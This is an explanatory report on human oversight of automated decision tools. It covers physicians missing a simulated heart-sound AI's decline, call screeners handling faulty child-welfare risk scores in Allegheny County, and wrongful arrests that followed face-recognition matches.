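The defence also does not help an organisation that relies on the review. If the AI is reliable enough that reviewers should defer to it, and they do, their approvals add no evidence about any particular case.

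## Physicians using a heart-sound AI that fails by stages

A reviewer who defers to a reliable AI can still be useful if they notice when it stops being reliable. Medical software can fail after months of working well, for example because of a technical fault or a change in the data it receives. Even a good system sometimes errs, so spotting one wrong answer is not enough, and the reviewer has to notice that errors have become more frequent. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI getting steadily worse.

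### The design

The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. "Abnormal" meant a murmur or similar noise from disturbed blood flow, and did not cover irregular, fast or slow heartbeats. An AI also classified every recording. Participants could replay each sound freely while viewing two graphs of it, so they always had evidence independent of the AI. The paper calls all of them physicians, but 18 (37.5%) were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors.

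The recordings came in four blocks of ten, each with five normal and five abnormal sounds. The researchers set the AI's verdicts by hand so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block they also paired each sound with graphs from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone badly wrong. Before the experiment, they told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests on recordings with known diagnoses.

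Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording alone, then saw the verdict and could change their answer, a form of cognitive forcing. Their first answers also measure how well people did without the AI.

### Accuracy fell, and few people noticed why

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. The forcing group's unaided answers showed no significant decline, although a group of 24 is too small to rule out a slight one. This suggests that the recordings probably didn't become much harder and that the participants probably didn't become too tired to judge them. The mismatched graphs don't seem to explain the drop either, because the forcing group saw the same graphs when giving their unaided answers. The AI's verdict was the main new information between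 a participant's first and final answer to a recording, so some people must have given up right answers because of it.

The AI's verdicts in the last block were all wrong, so participants' accuracy there equals the share of its errors they caught. Tossing a coin would have caught 50%. In the first block, participants would have scored 90% by copying the AI. They scored 81.5%, so they rejected between 10% and 21% of its right verdicts, depending on how often they caught the single wrong one.

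After the experiment, six people (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline. The other 30 did not, even though they had just received ten wrong verdicts in a row. These percentages are somewhat uncertain, because the two researchers who coded the written answers agreed only moderately at first. The direct question may also have led some people to report a change they hadn't noticed at the time.

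### How the 96% figure could mislead

In the forcing group, people's confidence in their own unaided answers had dropped by the third block, although those answers were about as good as before. Their trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure made participants overestimate the system and so doubt themselves when they disagreed with it.

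A simple calculation shows why this would be tempting. Suppose a participant working alone is right on 80% of recordings and their errors are independent of the AI's. The table shows how often the two would disagree and how often the AI would be the one that was right.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements per ten recordings | Disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.2 | 86% |
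| 90% (block 1) | 2.6 | 69% |
| 60% (block 2) | 4.4 | 27% |
| 50% (block 3) | 5.0 | 20% |
| 0% (block 4) | 8.0 | 0% |

If the AI really is 96% accurate, this participant should usually defer to it when they disagree, but by the second block they should usually keep their own answer. The 96% described the AI's performance on a past set of recordings, and a participant who still deferred in the later blocks was assuming that it still held. The growing number of disagreements was evidence against the figure, but someone who takes the figure as fixed can only explain them by supposing that their own hearing has got worse.

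The stated accuracy of 96% would have been slightly too high for these recordings even if the AI had worked properly. The researchers also told participants that the AI recognised 97% of abnormal sounds and 89% of normal ones. Those rates give an overall accuracy of 96% only if about seven in eight of the validation recordings were abnormal. The experiment used equal numbers of abnormal and normal recordings, for which the same rates give an accuracy of 93%.

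Schlicker and colleagues present this account as tentative, and the evidence for it is thin. Every participant heard the 96% figure, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. The difference in timing may also come from how the researchers measured the two attitudes. Participants rated their confidence on every recording but their trust only twice per block, and the trust ratings varied more from person to person, so a fall in trust would take longer to detect statistically. Over the whole experiment, trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, and confidence in the answers given after seeing the AI's verdict fell by nearly the same amount, from 3.39 to 3.04, also on a five-point scale.

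### The mixed record of cognitive forcing

Schlicker and colleagues expected the forcing group to reject more of the wrong verdicts. But in the last block it got 52.1% correct, compared with 64.6% for the group that saw the AI's verdict first. Its members were also no more likely to notice that the system had deteriorated. Individual scores varied widely, and a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 points for the 12.5-point gap. Forcing may therefore have done no harm, but the results give no evidence that it helped.

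Forcing had looked more promising in an earlier experiment. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, while others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

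When the AI was wrong, people followed it 48% of the time with one of these three forms of forcing and 64% without. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without, while people with no AI did so 49% of the time. Across all meals, AI users were right 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. Forcing must therefore have lowered accuracy by about five points on the meals where the AI was right, which nearly cancelled the gain on the others. Participants also tended to like and trust an interface less if they did well with it when the AI was wrong.

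In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found a similar trade-off in a small study of professionals. They had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. On the findings that experts usually agree about, radiologists who had to judge before seeing the AI's output were right less often when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and more often when it was wrong (66% against 62%). Taken at face value, these rates mean that requiring a first judgment reduces errors only if the AI is wrong in more than a third of cases. With so few radiologists, though, the differences could easily be due to chance.

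The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, which was about 5% of the judgements on which they had disagreed with the AI. Participants in the heart-sound study seem to have given way much more often. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and had instructions not to read the AI's confidence scores as real frequencies. Many of the heart-sound participants were students who had just heard that the AI was 96% accurate. These differences may explain the contrast, but neither study tested this.

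Other evidence is just as mixed. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who consulted a customised chatbot made better diagnoses than those with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first scored 3 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing may worsen automation bias.

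*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes a different technique, in which people got only part of the AI's explanation and had to work out the rest. They followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who got no explanation, but complete explanations worked even better.

Forcing gives reviewers their own opinion to compare with the AI's. They still have to decide which is wrong when the two differ, and reviewers who overestimate the AI's accuracy may discard their own opinion even when it is better.

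### Two standards for successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for success. The first requires the person and the AI together to do better than the AI alone, and the second requires them to do no worse than the person would have done unaided. No block met both standards.

| Block | AI alone | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than unaided people? |
|---|---|---|---|
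| 1 | 90% | No (81.5%) | Apparently yes |
| 2 | 60% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 50% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0% | Yes (58.3%) | No |

Beating the AI becomes easier as the AI gets worse. In the last block, participants needed only one right answer in ten to beat it, so beating it is weak evidence of good oversight. Comparing participants with unaided people is more informative in that block, because it shows that they would have done better without the AI.

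Doctors using the AI should be compared with whatever the organisation would use otherwise. A clinic whose doctors would classify the sounds themselves needs to know whether the AI makes them worse, while a screening service that could let the AI decide alone needs to know whether doctors improve on it.

Participants scored 8.5 points lower than the AI alone in the first block, when it was working well, and 58.3 points higher in the last, when it had failed completely. If reviewers always behaved like this and all errors were equally harmful, then roughly speaking, they would reduce the total number of errors only if the AI was completely broken for more than about one case in eight, and a hospital would hope to discover such a fault long before then.

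### Limits of the experiment

The participants worked in a quiet room on a single task, without the other information a doctor has about a patient. Knowing a patient's symptoms might have helped them reject the AI's wrong verdicts, while fatigue and time pressure in a clinic might have made them worse at it. The sounds came from an existing dataset, so no error affected a patient's care. In practice, a doctor who accepted a wrong verdict of "normal" could stop investigating a real heart problem.

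All participants completed the blocks in the same order, so the effect of the AI's decline is hard to separate from the effect of having already done 30 recordings. The last block combined a complete failure of the AI with mismatched graphs, so the researchers can't tell how much each contributed to the results. Real faults may also be subtler than the ones in the study, or come and go. But neither professional experience nor self-rated listening skill changed the main results, so the large number of students may matter less than expected.

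The blocks were also very short. In the table of disagreements above, the fall from 90% to 60% reliability adds fewer than two disagreements in ten recordings, which could easily be chance, so participants could reasonably have missed the fault at that stage. The evidence was much stronger by the last block, but they would have had to keep count of their disagreements to see it clearly.

### Finding a fault in the totals

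A hospital can do this counting for all its doctors at once. Suppose that 50 doctors each classify ten heart sounds a day before seeing the AI's classification. As before, the doctors are right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The doctors will disagree with the AI on 26% of recordings. If a software update then lowers the AI's accuracy to 80%, the rate of disagreement will rise to 32%.

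| | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements per doctor per day | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Disagreements across all 50 doctors | 130 | 160 |

No doctor could notice a change from 2.6 to 3.2, since their daily count would often be anywhere from one to four before the fault. The hospital's daily total is much steadier. While the AI is working properly, the total would reach 160 or more by chance on fewer than one day in 500. After the fault, it would reach that level about every other day, so the hospital would probably have a warning within the week. One doctor would need 50 working days to see as many recordings as all the doctors see in one day.

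Factories use the same method, statistical process control, to find faults on a production line. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to apply it to medical AI by setting limits on normal variation and treating results outside them as a breach. In practice, the limits would have to be wider than in this example, because doctors differ in skill and the mix of patients changes from day to day.

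Some of the methods reviewed in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* look for changes in the AI's predictions, such as a sudden rise in the share of abnormal results. That approach would have failed badly here. The AI labelled 60% of the sounds abnormal in the first block, 70% in the second, 60% in the third and 50% in the fourth. Half of the sounds were actually abnormal, so the AI's share was correct in the fourth block even though every verdict in that block was wrong.

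Counting how often doctors overrule the AI would work better, but it would miss part of the fault when doctors defer to the AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Cognitive forcing produces that record automatically, which may be a good reason to use it even if it does not improve decisions.

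A rise in disagreements between physicians and the AI doesn't show which is wrong. The AI may have broken, or the hospital may have taken on inexperienced doctors. To find out, someone has to check a random sample of cases against a more reliable test, such as an ultrasound scan of the heart. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests a similar audit, in which radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that an AI has passed as normal. It warns against waiting for staff to report incidents, because they report few of the problems with medical devices.

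Many institutions have no lasting arrangement of this kind, according to *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, so a system can stay in use while its performance declines unnoticed. The paper recommends that institutions make someone responsible for the monitoring and set rules for when to stop using the system.

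## Allegheny County: call screeners shown miscalculated risk scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a risk-scoring tool for child protection decisions in August 2016. A fault in the software gave staff wrong scores for some of the families they were assessing. Unlike the artificial fault in the heart-sound experiment, which put no patient at risk, this one affected real decisions. Staff often decided much as they would have with the right score, although there is no sign that they knew the software was faulty.

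The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) receives 15,000 calls a year from people concerned about a child, according to its *Allegheny County Human Services Plan* (2025). Many of the calls are about a need such as housing rather than abuse. A call screener takes down the caller's account, looks up the family in county records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. Some reports, such as those of bodily injury or sexual abuse, require an investigation by law. For most others, staff can choose whether to investigate, and they consult the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

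### What the score means

The tool's first version feeds county records on everyone connected with a report into two statistical models (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). The records cover earlier child welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice, behavioural health and demographics. One model estimates the chance that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years if it investigates, and the other estimates the chance that someone will report the child again within two years if it doesn't (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, 2022).

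The tool converts each estimate into a rank from 1 to 20, each covering 5% of cases. A 20 means the estimate is among the highest 5%, not that the outcome is likely. Every child in the report gets two ranks, one for another report and one for foster care, and staff see only the highest rank across all the children. If an only child ranks 15 for another report and 17 for foster care, the screen shows 17. A sibling with a 19 would raise it to 19.

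High scores are common because the tool shows the highest rank. It labels scores of 15 to 20, the top 30% of each scale, as high risk. But among reports where staff had a choice, 58% of children fell into this group, according to corrected figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). A screener who thinks "high risk" means that a family stands out from the others is therefore misreading the score.

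If any child scores 18 or above for foster care risk, the tool marks the report as a "mandatory screen-in". Staff can still decide not to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

Even a correctly calculated score is fairly weak evidence about one child. *Better Together?* (2025), a study of a similar tool elsewhere, cites an internal county report that measured the Allegheny model's accuracy in 2019. By that measure, the model ranks a child whom the agency later removed from home above a child it didn't remove 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also predict what callers and the agency will do over two years, whereas a screener mainly wants to know whether the child is in danger now.

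### How the scores went wrong

When a screener ran the tool, it fetched the family's information from county databases. Some of these queries wrongly returned zero, and the models calculated the score as if the zeros were true. Suppose a mother had been the subject of three earlier reports and had spent time in the county jail. If both queries failed, the models would treat her as having no such history, and her family might get a 12 instead of an 18, in which case the "mandatory" label would also be missing.

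Scores could also be too high, presumably because some entries in a family's records lower the estimated risk. The fault was hard to see because most scores were right or nearly right, and a 15 that should have been an 18 looked the same as a correct 15.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that staff saw with scores recalculated later from the stored records. Some of the differences came from changes in the adults' roles in a case, not from the fault. These roles can change as more becomes known, so the later data may name a different suspected perpetrator than the one identified on the day of the call. The researchers expected these changes to affect scores less than the false zeros did. Still, the recalculated score may sometimes include information that nobody had at the time of the call.

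### What the screeners did

The study used decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before staff had the tool, and from August 2016 to December 2017, when they were using it. De-Arteaga and colleagues left out reports that the law required the agency to investigate, reports on families already under investigation, and the 7.5% for which the tool showed no score. This left 27,575 records, one for each child in each of 11,802 reports.

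| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases, before and after the tool | about 45% |
| Cases that should carry the "mandatory" label, before the tool | 58% |
| Cases that should carry the label, after the tool | 71% |
| Cases that did carry the label | 66% |
| Cases that carried the label by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, true score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, other cases | about 30% |

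The tool clearly influenced which cases staff investigated. They investigated about as many as before, probably because the agency could not afford more, but chose more of those with high scores. But they did not follow the score blindly. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, they investigated about twice as often as in other cases with the same displayed scores.

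The outcomes suggest that these were good decisions. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that score range. The caseworkers who investigate don't see the score, so it can't have influenced them directly.

Staff were much less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that carried the "mandatory" label by mistake. The share for cases that carried it correctly must have been somewhat above 66%. If it was 71%, as it was for all cases that should have had the label, the difference was 14 points. That is about the same as the difference between how often participants followed right and wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff treated scores that were too high differently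 from correct ones.

Staff might have investigated most of the 57% even without the false label. Before the tool, they investigated about 45% of all cases and 58% of the riskiest. If their rate for the wrongly labelled cases would otherwise have been between these figures, the label raised it by at most about 12 percentage points.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reached a similar conclusion in a follow-up that used regression analysis. Staff showed a slight automation bias where overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval, and they avoided errors of omission when the score was too low. The second result is encouraging because errors of omission were hard to prevent in the flight experiments, but the settings differ. Pilots had relied on automation to detect problems, while each of these cases began with a person calling to report one, so staff already had a reason for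 concern when they saw a low score.

### Evidence from outside the model

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in the county. The interviews show where staff found reasons to disagree with the tool. They can't show how staff handled the miscalculated scores, because by then the tool had been in use for about five years and the county had revised it.

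Screeners got much of their evidence from the call. In one case, staff overrode a high score that seemed to come from the father's records, because they knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, they decided to investigate despite a low score because the caller had described worrying details about a visiting relative, and the tool had no information about the visit. Screeners also heard about custody disputes in which parents kept reporting each other. Every report counts towards the next score, so these disputes could raise a family's score without any new danger to the child.

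Staff could work around the false zeros by reading the county's database, which still held the information that the queries had failed to deliver to the models. A screener could therefore find the three earlier reports in the example above, even if the score did not reflect them. If the database itself had been wrong, the score and the screener's own reading would have shared the same error, leaving only the caller's account as independent evidence.

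Staff also knew how to read this information without a score, because they had done so before August 2016. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, but their data can't answer that. By the time Kawakami and colleagues visited, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool, and a fifth was unsure.

Accounts differ on whether screeners form a view before seeing the score. Cheng and colleagues describe them as making a recommendation and then running the tool, which would be a form of cognitive forcing. Kawakami and colleagues describe screeners as basing their recommendation partly on the score. They also watched a screener switch to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score. The score was too low to trigger the "mandatory" label, but the screener explained, "I have to recommend it". The same screener had said that the tool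 had never changed their recommendation.

### The cost of disagreeing

Staff had formal authority to override the tool, unlike reviewers who can only approve an output or pass it on. But they had to write an explanation to override a "mandatory" label, and did not have to write one to accept it.

Some also felt that managers were watching. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the labels, and several of the people Kawakami and colleagues interviewed believed there was an unspoken limit on overrides. One said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some admitted to ordering investigations they thought unnecessary. Families then had to go through these investigations, and the caseworkers who carried them out didn't know a score had prompted them.

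There was also some pressure not to investigate, since caseworkers complained about needless investigations. One supervisor declined to investigate a case with a score of 13 partly to spare them the work. An override can therefore result from a full caseload or from better evidence, and the statistics alone don't show which.

### Overrides and racial disparities

Cheng and colleagues originally found that if the agency had investigated every case the tool rated as high risk, there would have been a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children, which staff reduced to 9. The county then told them that it used different data and rules for excluding cases, and that their identifiers for individual children contained errors. Stapleton and colleagues repeated the analysis with the county's data.

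| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held after the correction. Staff using the tool produced a much smaller gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children than the tool would have produced alone. This is partly because the tool alone would have led to more investigations of both groups, but the relative difference was smaller too. Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to face an investigation under the tool alone, compared with 16% more likely under staff decisions.

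The table also shows that staff with the tool did little better on this measure than staff without it. By overriding the tool, staff mainly kept it from widening an existing gap. Fogliato and colleagues likewise found no significant change in disparities after the county introduced the tool. Rittenhouse (2026), however, found that it reduced disparities both in decisions to investigate and in removals from home. The evidence is more consistent on the harm that full automation would have done than on whether the tool made decisions fairer.

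Staff probably reduced the tool's disparities in an ordinary way, by discounting old records. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who saw no reason to count a ten-year-old prison term against someone today. If Black families have more old entries like this in county records, discounting those entries narrows the gap even when the worker isn't thinking about race. However, a smaller gap isn't automatically better. Cheng and colleagues point out that a difference in investigation rates could be justified if children in one group are at greater risk.

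The correction also reversed the comparison between the tool and staff. In the original analysis, the tool alone made the right decision for 51.0% of children, and staff did for 46.5%. The corrected figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate. The comparison was doubtful anyway, because it measured how well staff predicted the outcomes the developers had trained the tool to predict, while staff were trying to judge whether a child was safe.

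### Overriding a score without finding the fault

Staff could make better decisions than the faulty scores implied without suspecting that the scores were wrong. A family whose score was too low often had a long history that the software had missed. A screener who read that history, or heard something alarming from the caller, would recommend an investigation whatever the score was, even if they never looked at it. The higher investigation rate for these families shows that staff used other evidence, but not that they recognised the scores as wrong.

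A better test compares cases with similar true scores to see whether the displayed score affected the decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this for the cases that should have carried the "mandatory" label. Staff investigated roughly the same share of them whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. This is the strongest evidence that staff did not need the tool in serious cases.

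But this is hard to reconcile with another of the study's findings. The share of such cases investigated rose from 58% to 71% when the tool arrived, and the researchers attribute the rise to the tool. If they are right, the rate for cases that lost their label because of the fault should have stayed closer to 58%. Perhaps there were too few of these cases to measure the rate precisely, or perhaps the tool's arrival led staff to read everyone's records more carefully. The study examined past decisions without a randomised comparison, so it can't resolve the discrepancy.

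An override also corrects only one decision, and the software went on producing wrong scores for other families. Staff who disagreed with a score had little reason to suspect a fault in the database queries, because they often disagreed with correct scores too. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have found the fault if the tool had displayed the information behind each score, since a zero beside the name of a parent with a long record would look odd. But they warn that staff might instead have trusted the displayed figures and stopped checking the original records.

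The county chose to tell staff little about how the tool worked because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Staff tried to work it out by guessing scores before running the tool, or by running it with and without a family member included. Some of their conclusions were wrong. For example, they believed that more people in a report meant a higher score, but a larger number of children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score change from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information. It isn't clear why, and someone who knew so little about the tool couldn't tell a fault from normal behaviour.

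Staff also seemed to see little point in reporting problems. They told Kawakami and colleagues that they rarely got useful answers to their comments, and that some replies merely explained why the score was right. Several had given up commenting. The analytics team's monthly count of overrides could have been used to check the tool, like a hospital's count of disagreements with its AI, but staff felt that they were the ones being monitored.

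The county itself eventually found the fault, corrected the queries and gave researchers the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues praise this openness, which they consider much rarer than faults of this kind. Review failed to contain the errors in another public system, which Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud from 2013 to 2015.

### The tool in 2025 and 2026

The county replaced the first version in November 2018. The new version no longer uses public benefits records, and it considers the caller's allegations, but only in broad categories such as "Neglect" or "Caregiver Substance Abuse". An undated page from Allegheny County DHS still describes the tool as assisting screeners with general protective service reports, the type for which staff have a choice.

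Cheng and colleagues report in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) that the county had researchers examine the tool's ethics before launch and independently evaluate its effects afterwards. They summarise the evaluation as finding that accuracy improved for the children whom staff chose to investigate and perhaps fell slightly for the others. Such reviews can reveal problems in the tool's design, but catching a failed query requires someone to regularly compare live scores with recalculated ones.

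*The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026) reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination by the tool had been open since 2022 and had produced no public findings by July 2026. The source is an advocacy newsletter, and its account needs confirmation. The article also describes a $6 million federal programme to fund trials of predictive software in state, territorial and tribal child welfare agencies, including software for deciding which hotline calls to investigate. The government expected to choose the first recipients around the end of September 2026.

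## From a face-recognition match to an arrest

Allegheny County's call screeners could check a wrong score against a caller's account and years of records, but a detective trying to identify a stranger in a security video may have only the video. Face-recognition software can produce a name from it, and police in several US states have arrested innocent people after treating that name as a confirmed identification. Courts have not yet decided the facts in most of these cases, so many of the details are allegations from the arrested people's lawsuits.

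### How a search produces candidates

Police usually run a one-to-many search, which compares an unknown face with every photograph in a database, whereas a phone that unlocks for its owner compares one face with one stored face. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and a private firm filed for a Florida man named Robert Dillon, describes the steps. An operator enters a probe image, which is a picture of the unknown person. The software finds the face, may resize or enhance it, and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that represents its features.

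In most current systems a neural network produces the templates. Its developers have trained it to give similar templates to different pictures of the same person. A common measure of the similarity between two templates, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|)

The software calculates such a score for each photograph in the database and returns the highest-scoring ones as a ranked list, which can contain dozens or hundreds of faces. Some systems show the score as a percentage and others as a number from zero to 1,000. The ACLU points out that neither is the probability that the two pictures show the same person. How often two templates with a given score belong to different people depends on the software, the picture and the size of the database.

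### Why the top candidate may be innocent

Suppose that police search 10 million photographs, and that the software wrongly reports a match in one comparison per million. That sounds very accurate, but the number of comparisons is enormous:

expected false candidates = 10,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 10

If the culprit is in the database and the software finds him, the list has about 11 names, including his. A detective who picked a name at random would have a 9% chance of picking the culprit. If the culprit isn't in the database, all ten candidates are innocent. The number of false candidates grows with the size of the database. FACES, a Florida police system run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, held over 38.5 million images in 2022. At the same error rate, each search of it would produce about 39 false candidates.

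The operator could require a higher score. At one false match per 100 million comparisons, a search of 10 million photographs would produce a false candidate about one time in ten. But the software would also reject more true matches, especially those from poor pictures.

The ranking helps only if the right person is in the database. In 2018 test results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best face-recognition algorithm failed to find the right person in only 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs. Algorithms have improved since then. However, the 0.2% figure is for searches that used reasonably good portraits of people who were in the database.

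If an algorithm this accurate runs 1,000 searches and half of the culprits are in the database, it ranks the right person first in 499 of those 500 searches. In the other 500, the top candidate is wrong because the culprit isn't in the database. The top candidate is therefore the culprit only about half the time, even though the algorithm finds 99.8% of the culprits who are in the database. A detective usually can't tell whether the culprit is in the database without already knowing who the culprit is.

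Security footage makes errors more likely. Photographs in police databases are mostly mugshots and driving-licence pictures, taken from the front in good light. A ceiling camera may record a small, shadowed face at an angle, partly covered by a hat or a hand. The template then depends partly on the shadow and the angle, so the culprit's photograph scores lower and may rank below those of similar-looking strangers.

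Comparing the faces by eye is a limited safeguard, since the software picked the candidates for their resemblance. The ACLU cites an average error rate of about 30% for professional facial examiners in simulations of this task.

### Angela Lipps and the fake identity card

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake documents, including a US Army identity card, to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. A police investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake card through Clearview AI's software, which searches pictures collected from the web. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that the software returned a social-media photograph of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Elizabethton, Tennessee.

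The result meant Lipps resembled the picture on a fake card. Even a correct match would have established only whose picture was on the card, and a thief may well use someone else's picture. But Fargo detectives thought West Fargo had also submitted surveillance photographs of the thief. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, said in March 2026 that they had "assumed wrongly", according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*.

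The mistake then entered the legal record. FOX 9's earlier report, *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, describes charging documents stating that face recognition had matched Lipps to the suspect in the surveillance videos. According to Zibolski, nobody had made that comparison.

The assumption also deprived the detectives of a useful check. The search had used the card, not the footage, so the footage was separate evidence about the thief. Lipps says the woman in it has different facial features, a different build and different tattoos. If the detectives believed the software had already compared Lipps with the footage, they had less reason to make that comparison carefully themselves.

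Lipps alleges that a West Fargo police investigator with the same lead also considered her a suspect but declined to pursue a warrant. That would fit the department's policy, which, according to her complaint, prohibits officers from relying exclusively on face recognition. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* quotes her claims that no bank witness had identified her and that no transaction or other record placed her in North Dakota.

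NewsTalk 98.7, citing KVLY, reports Lipps's account that US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent 163 days in custody, 108 of them in a Tennessee jail and the rest in North Dakota. Court records indicate that part of the Tennessee detention concerned unrelated probation violations, so the match may not account for all of this time. Kramer's *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error* describes an email showing that six Fargo detectives learned of the arrest in July, nearly five months before the department says it knew.

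The detective, prosecutors and a judge agreed to drop the charges after Lipps's lawyer produced bank records to show that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. She was released on Christmas Eve. By then, she says, she had lost her home, her car and her belongings.

### Fargo's explanations

Fargo police first defended the investigation, but about a week later, on 24 March 2026, Zibolski apologised for mistakes in it (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). He had only just learned that the match came from West Fargo's software, not a state database. The department stopped using results from West Fargo's system and added more oversight of face-recognition leads.

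Lipps sued the city and the lead detective for $10 million in September 2026. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* summarises the defendants' answer to the suit from a local television report. The defendants deny that the detective presented her as positively identified or failed to investigate further, and maintain that investigators combined face recognition with other methods. They also claim several forms of immunity and emphasise that other agencies ran the searches. But they acknowledge that Fargo police had no formal written policy on face recognition and gave officers no in-house training in it.

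The apology and the denial are legally compatible, because police can arrest the wrong person without violating anyone's constitutional rights. The court would have to decide what the detective knew and what he told the judge. According to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026), the city wants the judge to dismiss the case permanently.

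A man in Jacksonville, Florida, had a similar experience, although in his case the software apparently found the right face. WUSF's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) calls him Nick to protect his reputation. During a police sting against men seeking sex with children, someone took Nick's photographs from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer while pretending to be him. Officers used face recognition to identify the man in the photographs and arrested him. They needed to find out who had sent the pictures, which even more accurate face recognition could not have shown. Nick spent a night in jail, had to live apart from his two children and lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees before prosecutors dropped the charges.

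### A line-up built around the match

Detectives often follow a face search with a photo line-up. An officer puts the candidate's photo among photos of fillers, people known to be innocent, and asks a witness to pick out the culprit. If the witness chooses the candidate, the police seem to have two identifications, one from the software and one from the witness.

A witness's identification may add little to a face-recognition match. The software picks a candidate who resembles the culprit, and police then fill the line-up with people who resemble the candidate. An innocent candidate will therefore tend to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up does, and an honest witness with an imperfect memory will tend to pick him.

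In an invented example, a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the line-up. The witness picks an innocent suspect 10% of the time if police found him in a way unrelated to his looks, but 40% of the time if they found him through a face search, because he resembles the culprit. If the chance of guilt before the line-up is 9%, as with the 11-name list above, a pick raises it to 38% for a suspect found in a way unrelated to his looks, but only to 13% for one found through a face search.

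Dillon's lawyers describe the sequence in his case in detail. Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer photographed the security footage with his phone as it played on a screen. The lawyers believe the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran these photographs, or images of no better quality, through its face search. A sergeant there told the lead investigator that the images showed "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers say the sergeant didn't tell the investigator how many candidates the search returned or how they scored, and that the investigator apparently didn't ask.

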